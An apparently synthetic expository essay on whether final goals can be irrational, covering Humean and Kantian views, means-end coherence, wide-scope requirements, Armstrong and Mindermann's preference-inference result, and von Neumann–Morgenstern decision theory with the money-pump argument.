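# Rationality and goals: whether any goal can be rational, and whether disagreement about values can be irrational

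## The question and the terms it needs

A theory of rationality is an account of what it takes for a person, or any other agent, to think and act reasonably. Philosophers broadly agree that it covers beliefs, which ought to answer to the evidence, and choices, which ought to serve the agent's goals. They disagree about whether it also covers the goals themselves. On one view, rationality concerns only how well beliefs, choices and goals fit together, so a highly rational agent could want anything. On the opposing view, some goals are themselves contrary to reason, and a person who has one has made an error of reason even if the rest of her thinking is in order. The dispute matters largely because it affects moral argument, where it bears on whether someone whose values differ sharply from one's own can be irrational, or only different or wrong.

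Jane thinks it is wrong to eat farmed fish, and Eric does not. (Both characters come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), where they argue about meat.) At a restaurant, Jane orders the lentils and Eric orders the salmon. An onlooker who sees only their orders can't tell why they disagree, because quite different disagreements can lead to the same orders. They may both think that any creature's pain matters, while Eric doubts that fish feel pain. Or they may be equally sure that fish feel pain, while Eric thinks a fish's pain matters very little compared with a good dinner. They may also differ on both points, in which case settling only one would not change what either of them orders.

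Whether fish feel pain is a question for biologists, and they have a good deal of evidence. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. Some bony fish have nerve endings that respond to crushing, heat and harmful chemicals much as those in mammals do. Fish that receive electric shocks or injections of acetic acid may breathe faster and stop feeding, and painkillers such as morphine and lidocaine reduce these reactions, more so at higher doses. Sceptics reply that fish have no equivalent of the mammalian cerebral cortex, which they consider essential to conscious pain. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues answer that fish do have a counterpart, but grant that few of the pain studies have been repeated in other species or settings.

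How much the pain matters is a different kind of question. Rey Planellas and colleagues observe that findings about welfare do not by themselves settle how anyone should act, because that also requires an ethical principle, and ethical principles differ. A utilitarian weighs the harm to fish against the benefit to people, while a defender of animal rights holds that fish have a claim to good welfare that such weighing does not capture. Jane and Eric could therefore accept the results of every experiment in the review and still make different choices about what to eat.

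### Credences, goals and reasons

Neither Jane nor Eric has to be certain about the biology. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain thinks rain is more likely than not, but isn't certain of it. For fish pain, credences of 0 and 1 both look hard to defend. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* quotes Key, one of the sceptics, who concedes that no single experiment at present could prove that fish do not feel pain, and the researchers on the other side concede that nobody can prove that any animal does. If neither claim can be proved, some possibility of pain remains, and a person's credence should reflect it. So even the factual part of their disagreement may be a difference of degree, with Jane fairly confident that fish feel pain and Eric doubtful.

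A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something she wants because it leads to another thing she wants. Suppose Jane campaigns for her office canteen to drop salmon from the menu because she wants fewer fish to suffer. If she learned that the canteen's salmon was grown from cells in a laboratory and had never been part of a living fish, she would have no reason to continue the campaign, but she would still want fewer fish to suffer. A means to a goal need not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts playing one measure as a means to playing a sonata, because the measure is part of the sonata. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's goals, given one's beliefs. Jane shows it when she petitions the person who writes the menu.

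A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, a belief or a desire. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe deliberation as weighing such considerations for and against the agent's options. The fact that a salmon makes a cheap and healthy dinner is a reason for Eric to buy it. If Jane is right, the fact that the salmon suffered is a reason for him not to. He can have both reasons at once and still have to decide which is weightier. Reasons for belief are typically pieces of evidence; for example, wet pavements are a reason to think it has rained. This definition does not settle whether a consideration can be a reason for someone who does not care about it at all, which is one of the main things in dispute.

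### Coherence, and responding to reasons

The word "rational" has two uses that are easy to confuse. One is structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of a woman who is incoherent because she believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Someone is also incoherent if he intends to shop for groceries today, believes that he must get on his bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on his bike. This is true whether or not the shopping is worthwhile.

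Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, writes that a person shows it when she believes what her evidence supports or makes "sensible decisions". A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race lacks it. People object that he bets despite having strong reasons not to. His attitudes need not conflict with one another, since he may want a thrill above all else and know the odds perfectly well.

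An observer can detect incoherence while knowing very little. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think he should drop the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist will think he should drop the second, and a third person may have no opinion on tax. All three can agree that Ravi's beliefs are incoherent. Judging substantive rationality requires more knowledge. To judge whether a young woman's plan to go to medical school is sensible, an observer has to know what she knows about her chances, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

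The phrase "the reasons one has" raises a difficulty, which another of their cases, taken from the philosopher John Broome, illustrates. Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. That fact is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it. For this reason Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, favour tying substantive rationality to evidence-relative reasons, roughly those that the agent's evidence makes available to her. They also argue that coherence is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind, so the two sorts of rationality are distinct. Some philosophers reject this division and keep the word "rational" for coherence alone.

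### Three claims about independence

People who hold that rationality is independent of goals may mean any of three claims. The neutral-standard claim is that one can state the requirements of rationality without naming any particular goal. The no-irrational-goals claim is that no final goal is irrational in itself. The separate-measurement claim is that one can establish how rational an agent is without knowing its goals. None of these claims follows from either of the others, but they sound similar, and people who accept one often assume the other two.

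The requirement to take the means to one's ends is a good example of a neutral standard. An agent violates it by intending one thing, believing that doing it requires a second, and not intending the second, whatever the two things are. The requirement to want what you have most reason to want also names no goal. But if everyone has strong reason to care about suffering, a person who is wholly indifferent to it violates this requirement, and his indifference is irrational. So one can accept the neutral-standard claim and reject the no-irrational-goals claim. One can also do the reverse. Someone might think that every rational agent must want to know the truth but may have any other goals. Her standard is not neutral, because it names a goal, but it only requires agents to add that goal to the ones they have and does not make any of those irrational.

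Measuring rationality is a separate problem, because someone can state a rule without mentioning goals and still need to know a person's goals to apply it. Suppose a stranger watches Eric buy salmon. The purchase serves Eric's goal if he wants a good dinner, but works against it if he wants above all to spare fish. Even if the stranger is sure that neither goal is irrational and that the means-end rule applies to both, the stranger can't grade Eric without knowing which goal he has.

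Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this problem mathematically. They split an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants it. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the agent does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy completely still has to infer a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π. The opposite planner, −*p*, does with any reward function what *p* would do with its reverse: −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Therefore −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If *p* is competent, an agent that wants *R* and pursues it well behaves exactly like an agent that wants the reverse of *R* and systematically acts against what it wants.

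The problem is general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is only the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and an agent that wants nothing and acts by rote is among the simplest explanations of all. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's goals or competence that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Asking Eric what he wants does not obviously help, since his answer is more behaviour, and to rely on it the stranger must already assume that Eric knows what he wants and reports it truthfully.

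This is a strong objection to the separate-measurement claim about choice, but a weaker one to the same claim about beliefs, because anyone who knows Ravi's views on tax can see that they conflict without asking what he wants out of life. A person could also accept the separate-measurement claim while rejecting both neighbouring claims. Suppose she believes that rationality requires caring about suffering, and that anybody who reasons without error about logic and evidence will come to care about it. She could then conclude from a flawless score on a test of reasoning that an agent was fully rational, without asking about its goals, even though her standard requires a particular goal and rules out some others. These views are consistent, though few people hold them together.

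### Four criticisms of a person's values

Jane could make more than one complaint, and they need different kinds of support. She might say that Eric's values are inconsistent. Perhaps he holds that equal pains matter equally no matter who feels them, accepts that fish feel pain, and gives their pain no weight. Jane can make this complaint without having a view of her own about fish. Eric could resolve the inconsistency by giving up salmon or by giving up the principle about equal pains, and the complaint doesn't establish which he should do.

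She might say instead that his view rests on a false belief. If Eric is relaxed about fish farming only because he thinks fish have no nerves for detecting injury, then the evidence about nerve endings removes his reason, and his attitude ought to change. Many moral disputes arise this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. We can test whether the criticism applies to Eric by asking what he would think if he learned the facts. If his view would stay the same, it didn't depend on the false belief.

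Or she might say that he is mistaken about what matters. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip describes a man whom only this criticism seems to fit. Ben strongly wants to avoid doing anything morally wrong. He knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but he sincerely believes that this suffering carries little moral weight, so he eats meat with a clear conscience. Worsnip supposes for the sake of argument that Ben is wrong about how much it matters. If so, Ben's error is about morality rather than biology, and his attitudes still fit together.

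Calling Ben mistaken assumes that there is something for him to be mistaken about. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, can easily call him mistaken. On their view, Jane's and Eric's beliefs cannot both be true, just as two contradictory beliefs about the age of the Earth cannot. Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as desires rather than beliefs, have to describe the disagreement differently. For them, Jane and Eric may have desires that cannot both be satisfied, but calling either of them mistaken needs further explanation.

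Finally, she might call Eric irrational, which criticizes how he has managed his own mind, given what was available to him. Getting something wrong does not by itself make him irrational. If Eric had learned from a good teacher and a respectable textbook that fish cannot feel pain, his belief might be false but rational, like Lois's belief that her fish was safe to eat. A man who concludes that fish feel pain because he read it in his horoscope may well be right, but he is still irrational. Inconsistency, at least when it is obvious, already counts as structural irrationality. The hard case is Ben, or an Eric who resembles him. Worsnip finds Ben structurally rational, but holds that he is substantively irrational if he has no good excuse for his moral error. Others would only call him wrong. The British philosopher Philippa Foot wrote that a man who rejects morality outright "can be convicted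 of villainy but not of inconsistency", and she did not think that his conduct had to be irrational either.

Two traditions disagree about such people. Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued that passions cannot be true or false, hold that no final goal is irrational taken on its own, though most of them, as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, accept that an agent's attitudes should cohere. Many are instrumentalists, who hold that rationality in action consists only of instrumental rationality and consistency among preferences. Kantians, named after Hume's German contemporary Immanuel Kant, also accept the demand for coherence, but hold that reason requires every agent to follow the moral law as well, whatever that agent wants. If the moral law forbids eating farmed fish, then on their view Eric acts against reason when he orders the salmon, even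 if his attitudes are coherent.

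## Taking the means to one's ends

The Humean view goes back to *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume attacked the idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that a good person lets reason win. By "passion" he meant desires and aversions of every kind, including calm ones such as kindness to children. He argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion.

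Hume distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Mathematical reasoning concerns abstract relations between ideas and doesn't by itself move anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes and effects has more to do with action, but only for someone who already cares about the cause or the effect. If Eric has no interest in dinner, learning which shop sells the best salmon won't send him there. Reasoning can direct a desire towards the things that would satisfy it, but the impulse comes from the desire. Hume adds that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. Since reasoning produces no impulses, it can't hold one back, and he concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

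Hume then gives a separate argument about truth. He writes later in the *Treatise* that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but Hume thinks a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than does his thirst, or his being over five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot be false or conflict with reason. We can call it unreasonable only because of a false belief that comes with it, as when a person fears something that does not exist or is wrong about how to get what she wants. Even then, Hume blames the belief. A man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once he learns that it tastes bad. But if no false belief is involved, Hume thinks a man could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without making any error of reason.

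The claim that passions represent nothing looks too strong, since people are usually angry at someone for something, whereas being tall isn't directed at anyone. Hume needs only the weaker claim that passions can't be true or false. Eric's desire for salmon is about salmon, but it isn't a claim that could turn out false. Hume's assumption about reason is harder to defend. If "contrary to reason" just means "false", then by definition no goal can be contrary to reason. But someone can think there are reasons for and against wanting things without thinking that desires are true or false. The argument shows that a final goal cannot be a factual mistake, but leaves open whether it can be irrational in some other way.

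### Irrationality without a false belief

Hume's argument may also prove too much for Humeans. If only beliefs can be contrary to reason, then failing to take the means to one's ends can't be contrary to reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard have read Hume as a sceptic about all rationality in action, and so not as an instrumentalist. Hume does say that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. Kieran Setiya has argued against the sceptical reading. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts one of the grounds for it, Korsgaard's view that Hume equates people's ends with whatever they do. If he did, nobody could fail to pursue their ends. But Hume says that people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends, which would make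 no sense if conduct and ends were the same thing.

False belief is a poor test of irrationality in action, whatever Hume believed. The philosopher John Broome imagines a hotel guest who knows that the building is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, though he has made no mistake of fact. Korsgaard points out that rage, depression or grief can lead to the same sort of failure. Acting on a false belief can also be rational. A driver who intends to get to Memphis, and stays on a highway because he believes it will take him there, may be wrong about the road, but his intention to stay on it fits his beliefs and his destination.

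### What the requirement forbids

Most philosophers now think the guest's fault lies in a combination of attitudes, like that of the man who intends to shop but not to get on his bike. More precisely, an agent is means-end incoherent if, at a given time, she intends to do *E*, believes that she will do *E* only if she intends at that time to do *M*, and does not intend to do *M*. Each part of this definition excludes cases in which the agent is not at fault.

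To be irrational for not taking the means to an end, a person has to intend the end, not just want it. Way's entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. He will fail to take the means to one of the things he wants, but that is not irrational. The person also has to believe that the means is necessary. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can rationally refuse to fly because she intends to take a cheaper boat.

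The definition concerns a belief about *intending* the means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a dentist to explain why. She believes that she can't pull a tooth without causing pain. She needn't intend the pain, because it will come anyway, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student knows that she will get her degree only if she hands in some final paperwork years from now, but she needn't intend to do so yet if she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, adds that people need a moment to adjust their intentions. If a swimmer intends to race tomorrow and believes that she must intend to register online, she isn't irrational if she takes a few seconds to form that intention, but she is if she has known this for a long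 time, registration is about to close, and she still doesn't intend to register.

With all these conditions in place, the requirement is undemanding, and the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz remarks that people may rarely get the chance to violate it. A person can satisfy it even if she picks a clumsy means when a better one would also do. Sergio Tenenbaum proposes a broader theory, which covers sufficient and merely helpful means and starts from what an agent is doing, not from what she intends. Brunero objects that the swimmer can be irrational about the race before she has done anything towards swimming in it.

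Kant illustrated the requirement's neutrality by comparing a doctor with a poisoner. A doctor who doesn't intend what he believes necessary to cure his patient is incoherent in the same way as a poisoner who doesn't intend what he believes necessary to kill his victim.

### The poisoner who will not buy poison

Kant called a demand of this kind a hypothetical imperative, one that commands an action as a means to something a person wills. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" does not apply to anyone whose ends the test would not serve. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone who is drowning nearby, applies to people whatever their ends. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant wrote that hypothetical imperatives need no special discussion, because whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason governs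 him. The proviso about reason is important because if willing an end simply included willing the means, nobody could fail to will the means, and an imperative would have no purpose. Interpreters therefore usually read Kant as claiming that reason *requires* a person who wills the end to will the means.

The requirement to take the means to one's ends can be read in two ways. Suppose a man intends to kill his rival and believes that he will succeed only if he intends to buy poison, but he does not intend to buy any. On the narrow-scope reading, if he has that intention and that belief, rationality requires him to intend to buy poison. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend to buy poison just because he has decided on a murder, a result philosophers call bootstrapping. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires him not to have that intention and that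 belief without intending to buy poison, so he can comply by giving up the murder. Kant has a further reason to avoid the narrow-scope reading, since on that reading reason would require the man to intend the purchase while the categorical imperative forbids it.

The wide-scope reading has difficulties of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* begins with a poisoner who can give up neither his intention nor his belief. He can be coherent only by intending to buy the poison. If people ought to take whatever means are necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy it after all. Michael Bratman replies that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and a man who cannot revise his ends is not governing himself. But the poisoner may not know that he cannot change his mind. He may deliberate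 carefully before deciding to buy the poison, and that looks like self-government.

It may be better to question the principle that if you ought to pursue an end, you ought to take the necessary means to it. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which requires him to accept the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it is doubtful that he ought to accept.

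Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, raises a different objection. Suppose the poisoner has a reason either to drop his end or to take the means. If he buys the poison, he does one of these two things and so acts as the reason recommends. Raz concludes that he has a reason to buy poison, which is the result the wide-scope reading was supposed to avoid. Broome answers with the case of a hungry person who could end her hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing herself. She has a reason to end her hunger, but it seems absurd to infer that she has a reason to kill herself. Raz has replied that she does have such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because other reasons so heavily outweigh it. If this reply is right, a defender of the wide-scope reading can likewise accept that the poisoner has a tiny, heavily outweighed reason to buy poison, and the objection does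 little to undermine that reading.

Another objection is that the wide-scope reading treats all ways of becoming coherent as equally rational. The poisoner could satisfy the requirement by talking himself out of the belief that he needs poison, which seems less rational than buying it or giving up the murder. It is less rational, but his evidence already counts against dropping the belief, so the means-end requirement doesn't have to rule that out too.

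The main alternative is a rule about what people ought to do, whatever they intend. If you ought to pursue an end, and a means is necessary to it, you ought to take the means. This rule doesn't support the poisoner, because he ought not to kill anyone. It also applies to people who lack the ends they should have. Raz describes Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares about nothing but her career. He argues that she has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food. The rule gives the right result for Annabel, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the poisoner who dithers. Way raises a similar problem about a man who decides, against his better judgment, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife. If he then takes no steps towards it, he seems irrational, although he ought not to take them. Someone who could equally well have gone to the beach or the mountains, chooses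 the beach, and never sets out also seems irrational. One needs something like the wide-scope requirement to say what these people have in common.

### Why be coherent?

Even if people agree that the poisoner is incoherent, they can still ask, as Niko Kolodny has, what reason there is to be coherent as such. Showing that coherent people generally do better would not be enough. That would be a reason to have a coherent disposition, and a reason to have a disposition is not always a reason to act on it. It is also not obvious that coherent people do better, since a person can become coherent by dropping a good end as easily as a bad one. A reason for coherence would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but reasons for beliefs are evidence that they are true, while reasons for action usually concern what the action would achieve or respect.

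Kolodny suggests that the requirement only appears to have authority. When we tell someone he is being irrational, we point out what he already believes he has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up the idea. Instead, she comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. This goes against her own judgment about her reasons, yet she seems to have corrected something, and Kolodny's account does not easily explain what.

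Raz agrees that having an end is no reason to take the means to it. His example is a woman who says she has resolved to buy a car, knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. Something is wrong with her whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz thinks the fault lies in how she functions as an agent, because people prone to this failure are less able to achieve anything they set out to do. It does not follow that she has a reason to change her mind on this occasion. Raz takes the same view of contradictory beliefs. If a person discovers that three of her beliefs can't all be true, she learns that one of them is false, but not which. If she dropped all three, she might give up two true ones.

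Raz also doubts that failing to take the means to one's ends is a special kind of failure. He imagines a teacher who believes that he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't care. Another teacher does care, and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential to teaching well, but fails to write them. Raz sees the same weakness in both, although only the second failure concerns means. However, an incoherent person feels some pressure to change her mind now, and his account does not seem to explain that pressure. Telling her that she is not functioning well is like telling her that her eyesight is poor.

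Other philosophers have looked for a reason to be coherent that applies in every case. Way suggests that intending an end without the means wastes effort, because the agent goes on monitoring her progress towards something she will not achieve. Bratman appeals to the reason people have to govern themselves, and Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits in deliberation. Korsgaard argues that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means, so the incoherent agent breaks her own commitment. She also argues that someone who always let herself be diverted from her ends would not have a will at all. This last point gives a person a reason to avoid constant incoherence, but not to avoid one lapse.

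R. Jay Wallace traces the fault to the agent's beliefs. Because she intends the end, she believes she can achieve it. She also believes that she can achieve it only if she intends the means, and that she does not intend the means. These beliefs can't all be true. Raz replies that the false belief is not what troubles us. Someone who wrongly believes she can do something may waste much effort on it, but someone who fails to take the means makes no effort. Wallace also has to assume that the agent knows what she intends, and people sometimes fail to notice that they never formed an intention.

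### The Tortoise

Some philosophers think it is misguided to demand a reason for taking the means to one's ends, and they draw on a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles tries to get a Tortoise to accept a simple argument: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, so the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but refuses the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still refuses the conclusion. More premises will not help, because he does not apply the rule that leads from premises to conclusion.

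The hotel guest resembles the Tortoise. Suppose we persuade the guest, who already has the end of staying alive, to adopt the further end of doing whatever instrumental rationality requires. He still goes on singing on the windowsill. Peter Railton concludes that a commitment to taking the means cannot be just one more end, which an agent could drop if she chose. He adds that anyone who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" is asking whether it would serve her ends, and so already relies on the principle she is questioning. But a sceptic can grant that this commitment isn't just another end. She can regard instrumental rationality as a capacity she has and ask why she should exercise it, a question that having the capacity doesn't answer.

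James Dreier goes further, arguing that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He claims that nobody can give reasons to a person who refuses to reason from ends to means, so accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being open to reasons at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what a person needs in order to respond to reasons does not show which reasons she has. Nobody can argue with the Tortoise, for example, until he applies the rule of inference, but the evidence may still give him reason to believe things that he would not reach by that rule. Similarly, the drowning person may give a bystander a reason to help even if the bystander needs means-end reasoning to work out how.

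### Does instrumentalism undermine itself?

Instrumentalists often argue that people are not rationally required to be moral if being moral would not serve their goals. Critics answer that the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to everyone, whatever their goals. If so, instrumentalists accept at least one requirement that does not depend on anyone's goals, which makes it harder for them to rule out others.

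The strength of this argument depends on what the instrumentalist claims. Way distinguishes the view that instrumental principles are the only principles of practical rationality from the view that what people have reason to do depends on their desires. The argument does not refute the first view. The wide-scope requirement applies to everyone, but it does not require them to have any particular goal, and one can consistently say that practical rationality requires nothing else. The second view faces a difficulty if people have reason to meet the requirement whatever they desire. Its defenders could look for a desire that every rational agent shares and that being coherent would help satisfy, though Way thinks finding one would take considerable argument.

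Korsgaard has another version of the objection. If reasons pass from ends to means, there must first be a reason for the end. The instrumentalist therefore needs a principle that people ought to pursue their ends, and that principle is not about means. Hubin replies by comparing an agent's fundamental values to what H. L. A. Hart saw as a society's basic rule for recognising law. According to Hart, a statute is legally valid if it meets the tests laid down in the basic rule, but the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid; people simply accept it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which was the test of every other measurement in metres, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct. Hubin thinks an agent's fundamental values are likewise neither rational nor irrational. They are facts about her, and for an action to be rationally advisable *just is* for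 it to stand in the right relation to them.

This reply makes the view consistent by making it more modest. Hubin says that calling an action advisable in this sense is not endorsing it, and that he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. But if this is all that "rational" means, an instrumentalist can't use the word to dismiss the poisoner's victim. Buying poison may be advisable for the poisoner in Hubin's sense, even though there may be a decisive reason for him not to.

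### The only kind of practical rationality

The claim that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality can mean several things. If it means that means-end incoherence is the only incoherence in action, it is false. A woman who believes she ought to see a doctor but refuses to intend to do so is incoherent, and so is a man who intends to spend Saturday in Leeds and also in Paris while believing he can't do both. An instrumentalist can instead claim that practical rationality is coherence in general, which includes means-end coherence and consistency among preferences. No argument considered so far refutes that claim.

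If people who say that all reasons are instrumental mean that reasons only ever pass from ends to means, then nobody has any reason to do anything, because there are no reasons for ends in the first place. They may instead mean that every reason for an action is that it would help to achieve something desired or valuable. A Humean can accept this, but so can a utilitarian who thinks that suffering is bad whether or not anyone minds it, so it doesn't support the claim that no final goal is irrational. It may also be false. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan considers a person who knocks before entering a friend's room. She knocks because that is what respecting her friend's privacy amounts to here, and Sylvan argues that it would misdescribe her thinking to say that she uses knocking as a means to promote respect for privacy.

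Finally, they may mean that people can deliberate only about means, so there is no serious question whether a final goal is worth having. This is close to what Humeans usually want to say, but the requirement of means-end coherence cannot establish it. A doctor and a poisoner can satisfy that requirement equally well, and their success does not show whether either had reason to want his goal.

Even an instrumentalist can criticise a final goal indirectly. Hubin describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She knows her efforts are hopeless, but she keeps trying as long as she wants the relationship, and everything else she cares about suffers. Amelia therefore has a good instrumental reason to stop wanting it, if she can, but Hubin does not conclude that the wish itself is irrational.

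## Consistent preferences and what they leave open

Means-end coherence offers little help to someone whose ends compete or who can't be sure what her actions will lead to. For example, Eric wants a good dinner but also wants to save money, and the kitchen may ruin the salmon. Decision theory covers such cases. Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) describes it as the study of how people make choices and how they should. In its standard form, the theory requires only that a person's preferences fit together in certain ways, and it is the most exact standard of rational choice that doesn't prescribe a goal.

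John Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preferences can be irrational, alone or in combination. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational. Instrumentalists who demand consistency among preferences are moderate Humeans, and Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, treats decision theory as the formal statement of their view. Decision theory does not assume that people are selfish. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, attribute the impression that it does partly to examples about money, and point out that the theory applies equally to someone who wants to help others or build fair institutions.

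### Four axioms and a theorem

The theory deals with preferences among outcomes and among lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. *A* ≻ *B* means that the agent prefers *A* to *B*, *A* ∼ *B* that she is indifferent between them, and *A* ≽ *B* that she likes *A* at least as much as *B*. The lottery *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* gives her *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for such preferences, which textbooks now usually state as four:

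- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all *A* and *B*, *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*, or both.
- Transitivity: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
- Continuity: if *A* ≻ *B* ≻ *C*, then for some probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *B* ∼ *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order. For every *C* and every *p* above 0 and up to 1, *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

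Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u*, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

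Suppose Eric likes well-cooked salmon best, then lentils, then overcooked salmon. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of well-cooked salmon, with overcooked salmon as the alternative, is exactly as good to him as lentils for certain. If that chance is 0.6, lentils must have a utility of 0.6. Now suppose the restaurant overcooks three salmon in ten. Ordering salmon has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is higher than 0.6, so he orders it. If the restaurant overcooked half, the expected utility would be 0.5 and he would order the lentils.

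Eric doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. The theorem shows that his preferences have the same pattern as those of someone who did. The utilities only record that pattern and don't measure pleasure. Their scale is arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiplied all of Eric's utilities by ten and added twenty, the new values of 30, 26 and 20 would represent the same preferences.

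### The benefactor and his opposite

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but multiplying it by −1 reverses every preference. If a benefactor's preferences satisfy the axioms, so do those of an opposite who prefers *B* to *A* whenever the benefactor prefers *A* to *B*. The opposite can compare any two options because the benefactor can, and reversing a ranking without cycles doesn't create any. The gamble that the benefactor finds exactly as good as the middle option is also exactly as good to his opposite. And if mixing in a third option never changes the benefactor's order, it never changes the reverse order.

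The two men would behave differently. Suppose the benefactor's utility is the number of lives he saves, and he must choose between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving thirty or nobody. The gamble has an expected utility of 15 and the safe option 10, so he gambles. His opposite's expected utilities are −15 and −10, so he saves the ten, though he would rather save fewer. (In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, an agent with reversed goals behaves just like the original, but only because it systematically acts against what it wants.) The opposite weighs his options as carefully as the benefactor does, so any criticism of one man based on the axioms applies to the other too.

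### The money pump

An agent who violates the axioms may object that she never agreed to them. Some defenders reply that the axioms are obvious once she understands them. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the theory, compared them to laws of logic. Another reply, which Filipović describes as highly popular among philosophers, is the argument now known as the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955.

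A collector owns print *A*. She prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. A dealer offers her *C* in exchange for *A* and one dollar, and she accepts because she prefers *C* to *A*. He then offers her *B* for *C* and a dollar, and then *A* for *B* and a dollar, and she accepts both times for the same kind of reason. After three swaps, each of which she preferred to make, she has the print she started with and is three dollars poorer. The dealer knew nothing that she didn't know, and he can repeat the same trades. The argument doesn't depend on a love of money, because he could ask for anything else she values instead of dollars.

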